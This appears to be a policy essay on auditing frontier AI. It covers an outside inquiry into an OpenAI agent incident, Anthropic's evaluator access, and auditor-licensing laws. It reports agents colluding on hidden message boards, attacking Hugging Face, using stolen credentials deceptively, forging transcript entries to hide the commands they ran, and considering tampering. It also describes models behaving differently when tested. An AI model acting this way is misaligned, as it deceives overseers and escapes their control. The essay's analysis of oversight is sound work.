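The day before METR agreed terms with OpenAI, it listed what a full inquiry would need. The table compares The Decoder's summary of that list with what the investigators had.

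| Access that METR wants | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
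| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes | Outside the agreed scope |

Retraining experiments, the fifth kind of access, would help most with finding a cause. If developers retrain a model without certain material and the bad behaviour disappears, the material probably contributed to it. METR considers these experiments a useful addition to the other four kinds. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

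OpenAI said that it had shut down and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could test whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse.

The inquiry's scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, and whether the company's planned changes would work. It did not cover agents' use of unapproved message boards during training, which had been happening since May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Readers can therefore learn much from it about what the agents did over a few days, but little about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

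### How reliable the findings are

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so they could read a little over 90% of the activity itself.

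An auditor can use this method without relying on the company's assurance that its data are complete. But the method compares two sets of the company's records, so it would not reveal anything missing from both.

The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. They had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and the investigators found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests of the technique. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had enough control over the system that stored it to alter or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so to any important extent.

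A financial auditor also has to allow for forged records, but usually knows who had a reason to forge them. Here OpenAI and the agents could each have withheld or altered evidence, for different reasons. Even if OpenAI had cooperated honestly, the agents could still have misled the auditor.

The three investigators could not read all the material in six days. Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). The investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only some of it.

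The investigators caught several serious mistakes by their analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. When one of those agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

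The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, describes relying on AI to investigate AI as a paradox that may recur as AI becomes more powerful. A second reading by another developer's model would probably have reduced the risk of missing a lie, but OpenAI would have had to share confidential transcripts with a competitor's system.

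These limits affect some findings more than others. The evidence that agents communicated and attacked Hugging Face together is strong, because it appears in both the message board and the transcripts, and Hugging Face recorded the attack independently. The estimates of how many agents considered tampering are less certain, because they depend on how the analysis model sorted the transcripts. Looser criteria raised some of the earlier estimates from 20% to about 50%.

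### A good precedent or a restricted inquiry?

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. He cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and given METR and Redwood data on only one week. He asked what else OpenAI had withheld from the two organizations, and whether they had seen evidence about other websites its agents had used, after outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German site.

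Blumenthal's criticism of the dates is largely right. The official period was 18 days, but almost everything the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. Blumenthal is less persuasive when he suggests in his letter that OpenAI was uncooperative, because Wijk and colleagues say it supplied more data several times at their request.

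Wijk and colleagues call the inquiry an "excellent precedent." They value having arrived early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and they found its researchers forthcoming. The extra visits also support their view. Before each one, the investigators had told OpenAI what was missing, and the new material from each visit led them to expand and revise their report substantially. The prospect of a published warning about incomplete data probably gave them some leverage.

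That leverage depended on OpenAI wanting a credible report. Another developer could accept the embarrassment or never invite anyone, and unlike some accident boards, the investigators had no legal power to insist. The investigators also admit they worried about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

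The investigators' admission that they were under pressure shows that the auditor's inequality is incomplete if F counts only fees. METR had no fee to lose, but its work depends on good relations with the companies. It could lose future access if it published a harsh report, and an auditor without access to any company has little to publish. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but a reader cannot tell how it changed the text.

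The inquiry does well on some of the six design features and badly on others.

| Design feature | What happened | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker | OpenAI decided whom to invite | Weak |
| Who pays it | METR took no fee, but accepted computing credits and needs future access | Fairly strong |
| What it may see | Investigators saw full reasoning in most transcripts, but could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly | Mixed |
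| Who re-checks it | No second team examined the same material | Weak |
| What is published | Investigators published a long report with its terms, limits and most important redactions described | Fairly strong |
| What follows from a bad finding | OpenAI had no duty to act on the findings | Weak |

The report did give others information they could use. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing on 30 September at which METR's president, Chris Painter, presented the report's findings. Altman, who ran OpenAI, declined to appear, according to the subcommittee's chairman. Senators could therefore hear from the investigators about the agents, but not from Altman about the company's decisions, which the inquiry had not covered either.

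The inquiry therefore set a good precedent for access, but it would be bad if other companies treated its scope as normal. A developer should not be able to exclude what its managers knew from an investigation into what its agents did.

### Closer access at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic began giving outsiders much closer access than before. Under the older terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal report, and could not examine the evidence behind it. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review, but did neither.

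Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access." The company wanted evaluators to see information too sensitive to publish and to give the public their reasoned conclusions.

METR published its first results under the closer access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Outsiders with only Anthropic's published report would have had much less reason to question the company's judgement.

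Part of the reason was a difference in tone between the public report and a private version that METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but it conveyed more certainty than the company had. An auditor can notice this in an afternoon by comparing the two versions, which readers of only the public one cannot do.

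The public still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

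The arrangement provides access similar to AAL-2, and in some respects more. But METR published its results only three weeks after the announcement, whereas AAL-2 requires months at least. Anthropic also still chose its evaluator.

### Limits that better access would not remove

Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

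Auditors can often learn more from a model's written reasoning, which the investigators at OpenAI used to work out what the agents were trying to do, but this source may not last. Blumenthal's letter quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, as "less monitorable" than earlier models. The letter also cites a warning from Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, that technical changes in Astra could make such investigations harder. These changes let the model do more of its reasoning in internal calculations that never appear as text.

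At the Senate hearing, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied. He said researchers had already seen a model reason partly in a form they did not fully understand and had no reliable way to monitor. Hobbhahn's company sells evaluations and he was asking for more of them, but here he was acknowledging a limit on what evaluators can do.

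Findings also go out of date quickly. METR's review of 5 November covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. That delay is too long for a customer or regulator who needs to know about today's model. Auditors could repeat some automated tests whenever a model changes. Judging how a company makes decisions takes longer, but the conclusions should also stay valid for longer.

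Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, doubts that the field is ready for much of the auditing that people now propose. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. Cotra has practical experience and supports a role for outside evaluators, and so has no obvious reason to belittle the work.

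The objection applies much less to factual questions about a company. An auditor can find out whether OpenAI ran a test, who approved a release or how many agents used a message board, even if nobody can yet say how likely the next model is to cause a disaster. If an audit report mixes the two kinds of finding, readers could take an expert's guess about risk to be as certain as the facts.

Finally, too few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent tasks is to expand audit organisations quickly without lowering their quality. Auditors of frontier AI need to understand models, computer security and corporate decisions, and Anthropic adds that they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. This probably excludes some of the best-qualified people, because they have worked for developers and still own stock.

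METR carried out the four-company pilot alone, supplied two of the three investigators at OpenAI and reviewed Anthropic's reports. A mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about several competitors at once. A second opinion on its work at Anthropic would require another team with similar skills and access. In October, Anthropic named only two other evaluators it was already working with, SecureBio and Accenture.

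## Who should choose, pay and license AI auditors?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the outsiders who examined them in 2026, and either company could have invited someone else or nobody. No government had approved METR or Redwood Research or set rules for their work. That year, lawmakers in several states and in Congress tried to give outside auditors legal status. Many of their proposals would have the government license private firms to check developers instead of doing all the checking itself.

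### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets," partly with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In such a market, a government would decide what result it wants, for example that a model gives no real help to someone making a biological weapon. It would license private firms to work out the detailed rules and check that developers follow them. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms, which would compete for the work, and the government could revoke the licence of any firm that did the job badly.

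Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues for what he calls "private governance", which he compares to the supervision of banks. The non-profit Fathom turned his proposal into a model law, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Legislators now call the licensed firms independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Supporters of private verifiers think officials are badly placed to write safety rules for frontier AI, because officials understand the systems less well than the companies do and any rule they fix in advance may soon be out of date. A private verifier works closer to the technology and can change its tests as the models change. Supporters also expect competition between verifiers to produce better standards.

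The argument from competition is the weakest of these. Competition usually benefits the buyer, here the developer, which may prefer a quick and lenient verifier. Hadfield answers that the government sets the required result, so verifiers can compete only on price and ingenuity in reaching it. This could work for results that an official can measure, such as how often a safety filter lets a forbidden request through. It works less well for rare disasters, where a clean record proves little. The government would then have to judge the verifier's methods, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

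### What became of California's SB 813

California's legislature had repeatedly taken audits out of AI bills before it tried licensing. Early versions of SB 53 and of bills on companion chatbots and health care all required independent audits, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) recounts. Business groups objected that hardly anyone could do the work. In a letter about a related bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and pointed out that it lacked comprehensive standards. The objection is partly true but circular, since few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would address this by having the state first decide who counts as a competent verifier, and legislators could require audits later.

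Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, although AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed in 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the final text, which is Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms the signing and gives 1 January as the law's effective date.

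AI Frontiers describes a bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. This seems to be an earlier version, since the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes such a shield. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under that version, would-be certifiers would also have audited their own independence from the industry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*.

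The enacted law includes neither provision. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can still show a jury that it passed, but the victim starts with no extra burden.

Legislators weakened the bill in other ways too. The summer version would still have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for bare compliance with the law and one for systems that go well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for approving and removing IVOs by 1 January 2028, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that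 the state must certify verifiers by that date, but the enacted deadline applies only to the criteria for choosing them.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), and it sets no level of safety that a model must reach. California has therefore adopted the licensed verifiers from Hadfield's plan without the two requirements that were supposed to keep them strict.

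A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws must first join a state register. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from judging systems they helped to build and from taking on clients if a financial or other tie would probably impair their independence. It also requires them to list what they could not see. The auditor delivers the report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

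### The other schemes

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to none, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes.

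The auditor in Illinois reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. One of the developer's main duties is to write and follow a "frontier AI framework," which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Since each developer writes its own framework, a company with modest promises could pass more easily than one with ambitious promises. This could reward developers for retreating from specific pledges, as several did in 2026.

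The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan congressional proposal from June, would also have had licensed IVOs assess whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The draft defines these as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh a faster search for new medicines against a small chance of a pandemic. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and the developer would be free to hire the more optimistic one.

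The table compares the two enacted schemes with the June draft on the six design features. The Illinois and federal columns rely mostly on the Assembly committee's summaries. The information on Illinois penalties comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Design feature | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | Federal draft of June 2026 |
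|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker | The developer, if it wants an audit at all | The developer, every year | The developer, twice a year, from federally licensed IVOs |
| Who pays it | The developer, at market rates that cannot depend on the result | The developer | The developer |
| What it may see | Whatever the developer agrees to show | All materials reasonably necessary | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
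| Who re-checks it | The state may investigate complaints about an auditor | The attorney general and the emergency management agency may read the reports | A federal centre reviews the results and can revoke a licence |
| What is published | Details of auditors and their methods | A high-level summary of the findings | Occasional federal reports on all audits combined |
| What follows from a bad finding | Nothing automatic | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, if the attorney general acts | The centre can refer the case to the US attorney general |

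Under all three schemes, the developer chooses its auditor. The schemes differ most in access to evidence. Illinois and the federal draft would give auditors a legal claim to evidence that METR and Redwood had to negotiate for. None of the schemes provides for a second team to repeat a sample of an auditor's work.

The federal draft became the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July. According to AI Frontiers, it would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, though it would let the government block dangerous models and would not override stronger state laws. Without binding standards, an IVO would have little to measure a developer against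 except the developer's own framework.

Connecticut and Virginia have begun more cautiously. A law Connecticut passed in the spring allows its consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court without fully protecting it. That benefit gives developers a reason to volunteer, which California's scheme mostly lacks, but it also makes a lenient certificate more valuable. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study and recommend how the state could license IVOs. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. The coalition advised lawmakers on several of these measures.

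### The White House accord

Developers may hire their first auditors under a voluntary agreement rather than under any of these laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start."

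The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This standard suits incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents did things OpenAI had not intended. It would not cover a model that behaves as its designers intended but is dangerous because they did not intend it to be cautious enough.

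Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a report that still calls the accord "nonbinding." Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

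- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Each company is therefore due to hire its auditor a month before its deadline for adopting the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The auditor's work has no deadline, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December and receiving a report years later. The published list names no auditors. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators, so it might be able to meet the hiring deadline without hiring anyone new.

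Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep the promise with a thorough examination, and another with a narrow review by a firm that helped design its controls. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. She is still right about the gap, but accreditation is only one way to fill it.

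### An audit law that already exists

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) says third-party assessment can fail if assessors overlook the most consequential ways a system can cause harm, if they neglect the harms that affect people most, or if the arrangement protects AI companies more than the public. The centre cites a New York City law on hiring software whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change much.

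New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or sort job applicants. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the previous year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor's main task is to calculate the share of applicants the software selects from each sex and ethnic group, then divide it by the share for the most successful group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software.

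*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined the law's first months. Its 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides whether its software does so. A company whose recruiters glance at the software's ranking before choosing can conclude that the law does not apply, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is right. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," because a missing audit does not show whether an employer complied. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had an incentive to decide they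 were exempt.

The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one apparent violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

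This last comparison, a back-check, exposed a weak regulator much as the engineers in Gujarat exposed weak auditors. The regulator had no client to please, so its failure had more to do with effort and skill than with fees. A licensing body for AI auditors could fail in the same way.

Illinois avoids part of New York's problem because its audit duty depends on a company's revenue and the computing power it uses for training, which are harder to dispute than a recruiter's role. California repeats more of the problem because developers there decide whether to have an audit, so the lack of one will prove nothing. The state can also investigate a registered auditor only after a complaint, and clients have no reason to complain about a lenient auditor. The auditor's own staff would be best placed to complain, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation.

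### Can developers be allowed to hire their own referees?

An essay in AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, which gives an IVO a financial reason to relax its standards. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money. Supporters of licensing could reply in several ways, and the record of checkers captured by those they were meant to check supports some of these replies more than others.

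**Revoking licences.** A verifier that could lose its licence for a false report has more to lose by lying. In the auditor's inequality, b × P ≥ F, the licence is part of the penalty P. But there are so few frontier developers that losing even one as a client would also hurt. Suppose a verifier has five developers as clients, each paying $5 million a year, and expects to keep them for four years. Before costs, its licence is worth $100 million. If an honest report would drive away one client, F is $20 million, and honesty is at least as profitable as lying once the chance of exposure reaches 20%. If two other developers would then leave as well, F is $60 million and the chance of exposure has to reach 60%.

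The evidence on revocation alone is discouraging. Auditors in Gujarat could already lose their licences under the old rules but still reported false readings, presumably because they did not expect anyone to check. Revocation is also hard to use when few firms can replace the one that loses its licence. After Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, US prosecutors settled with KPMG in 2005 over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, reportedly in part because they feared losing another. Connecticut's pilot will have at most five IVOs, so a regulator there could face the same problem.

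Rules against conflicts of interest work best on side payments. California's SB 813 bars an IVO from accepting pay that depends on the result, and the state's AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own work. Such rules might have limited Andersen's other work for Enron, but they don't address the ordinary audit fee, since both explicitly allow reasonable payment by the client.

California also weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred them from doing so for a year after the audit. The enacted version bars them only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer can sign a favourable report and apply for a job there the next day. Licensed accountants are exempt from the new independence rules if they comply with their own profession's, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against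 them. The profession's long-established rules did not prevent Andersen's failure at Enron.

Rules about money also cannot remove the pressure to keep companies willing to invite outsiders, which METR's unpaid investigators felt at OpenAI. A legal right of access, such as the one Illinois gives its auditors, removes only part of that pressure, because the developer can choose a different auditor the next year.

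Under **assignment by a third party**, a public body would pick the auditor and the developer would have to accept it. The developer then could not threaten to withhold future fees or access. None of the state laws or federal proposals compared here assigns auditors this way, although random assignment was part of the package that worked in Gujarat.

A simple lottery would suit frontier AI badly, because the team best at assessing biological weapons risks may know little about computer security. The public body could instead keep a list of qualified teams for each kind of risk and draw from it, excluding any team with ties to the company. Developers might object that a stranger would see their most valuable secrets. They could reasonably ask for strict confidentiality and the right to reject a team with links to a competitor, as long as they had to give a reason and someone else decided whether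 it was good enough.

Developers could also pay a levy into a shared fund that pays the auditors. Anthropic makes a similar proposal in a policy framework that the Assembly committee quotes. It asks governments to fund evaluators or arrange "pooled funding" so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. It also wants evaluators to be free to publish their concerns, except for confidential information. Anthropic would benefit if all its competitors had to accept the outside scrutiny it already receives, but the proposal would also reduce its influence over its evaluators.

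The amounts are small for companies of this size. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, six developers would need to contribute $30 million a year in total. Setting the levy too low would lead to poor audits, as underpayment did in Gujarat. Fixing it in law could help protect it from the kind of squeeze that meat inspectors' budgets have faced.

Paying auditors from a pooled fund achieves little if the developer still picks the auditor, because lenient firms would get more appointments and so more money from the fund. Assigning auditors independently probably does more on its own. Gujarat's current scheme assigns auditors to plants, and the plants pay them. A legislature that can pass only one of these reforms should stop developers from choosing their auditors but let them keep paying.

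### Who oversees the body that chooses?

If developers don't choose their auditors, whoever does gains a great deal of influence. Under the federal draft, the commerce secretary would set up the centre responsible for licensing and appoint its director. AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. The donations are legal, and there is no evidence that they have bought a lenient auditor. But a developer that cannot influence its auditor has more reason to influence the official who appoints one. The PCAOB's troubles also show how much a change of political leadership can affect a body that oversees auditors.

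Encode, an advocacy group, raised a similar worry about SB 813 while the bill still included a commission. It asked that the legislature appoint some of the members so that no single branch of government would have too much influence. McNerney agreed to give each house one appointment, but a later version of the bill dropped the commission and gave the power to approve IVOs to an agency under the governor.

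Overlapping laws could provide some protection. If Illinois and the federal government each required an audit of the same company, and different people carried them out, each audit could be used to check the other, at least on factual matters such as whether staff ran the tests they described. But SB 813 requires California's agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, including by accepting reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. That would save developers money, but if other governments did the same, they could all end up relying on one auditor's mistake.

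## Can people check AI systems for themselves?

With distributed verification, anyone with the skill can test a claim from published evidence, so people don't need to rely on a single auditor. One of the clearest examples comes from mathematics and involves a frontier AI company.

### A proof that needed no reputation

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people announce proofs of it every year and are almost always wrong. Anthropic also stood to gain from the news. Instead of a normal paper, Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code.

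The code was in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

People can still misread what Lean has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The post also covers 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did.

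The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the community's blog, explains how members ruled out four possible faults.

| Possible fault | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not really the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge used the definition in Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
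| The code proves some other statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with the library's definition |
| The checking program has a bug | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

The last fault was a serious possibility because AI agents had become good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a bug in one checker is unlikely to exist in another.

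Anthropic's model Claude produced the proof and, under Breitner's supervision, also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. In a company audit, this would be a clear conflict of interest. It mattered little here because Lean's official kernel and checkers written by other people gave the same result.

Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) supplies the files and commands. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took Sutherland less than four minutes on a powerful machine. Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and published his scripts and a log of the problems he met. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a version of about 76,000 lines, posted by Anthropic staff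 on 25 November, passed all six checkers he ran.

Most people will never run these programs. They rely on the many strangers who did, any of whom could have become famous by finding a mistake. Alpöge's standing as a number theorist probably helped persuade those strangers to spend a day on his code, but it was not why they accepted the proof. They also did not have to understand the proof before accepting it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation still relies on thirteen steps that it does not prove in ordinary mathematical terms.

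### Why a safety claim is harder to check

Lean's definition of the Riemann hypothesis is two lines long. Nobody has written a comparable definition of "this model gives no real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon," so a proof checker has no formal statement to verify.

A proof also covers every case, while a test covers only the cases somebody tries. If a model fails with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing no failure in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tries, testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 tries. A model that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail up to about 100,000 times a day.

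The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI accepts that they never fully will. When its staff tried out a model built to work alone for very long periods, they saw unwanted behaviour that had not appeared in the company's existing evaluations.

Models, unlike proofs, can also behave differently depending on who is testing them. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The differences were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder for testers to spot. An anonymous member of the public may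 therefore see more typical behaviour than a developer's own staff.

However, members of the public can often disprove a safety claim that they could never confirm. No number of clean tests can prove that a model never does something, but one example that others can reproduce is enough to refute the claim.

### Public tests under pressure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and a leaderboard ranks the results. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known leaderboards, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so no developer writes the questions or marks the answers.

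*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few large developers could still improve their ranking. The site let them test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can use this data to train models that please the site's voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

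Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. If the 27 versions were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average.

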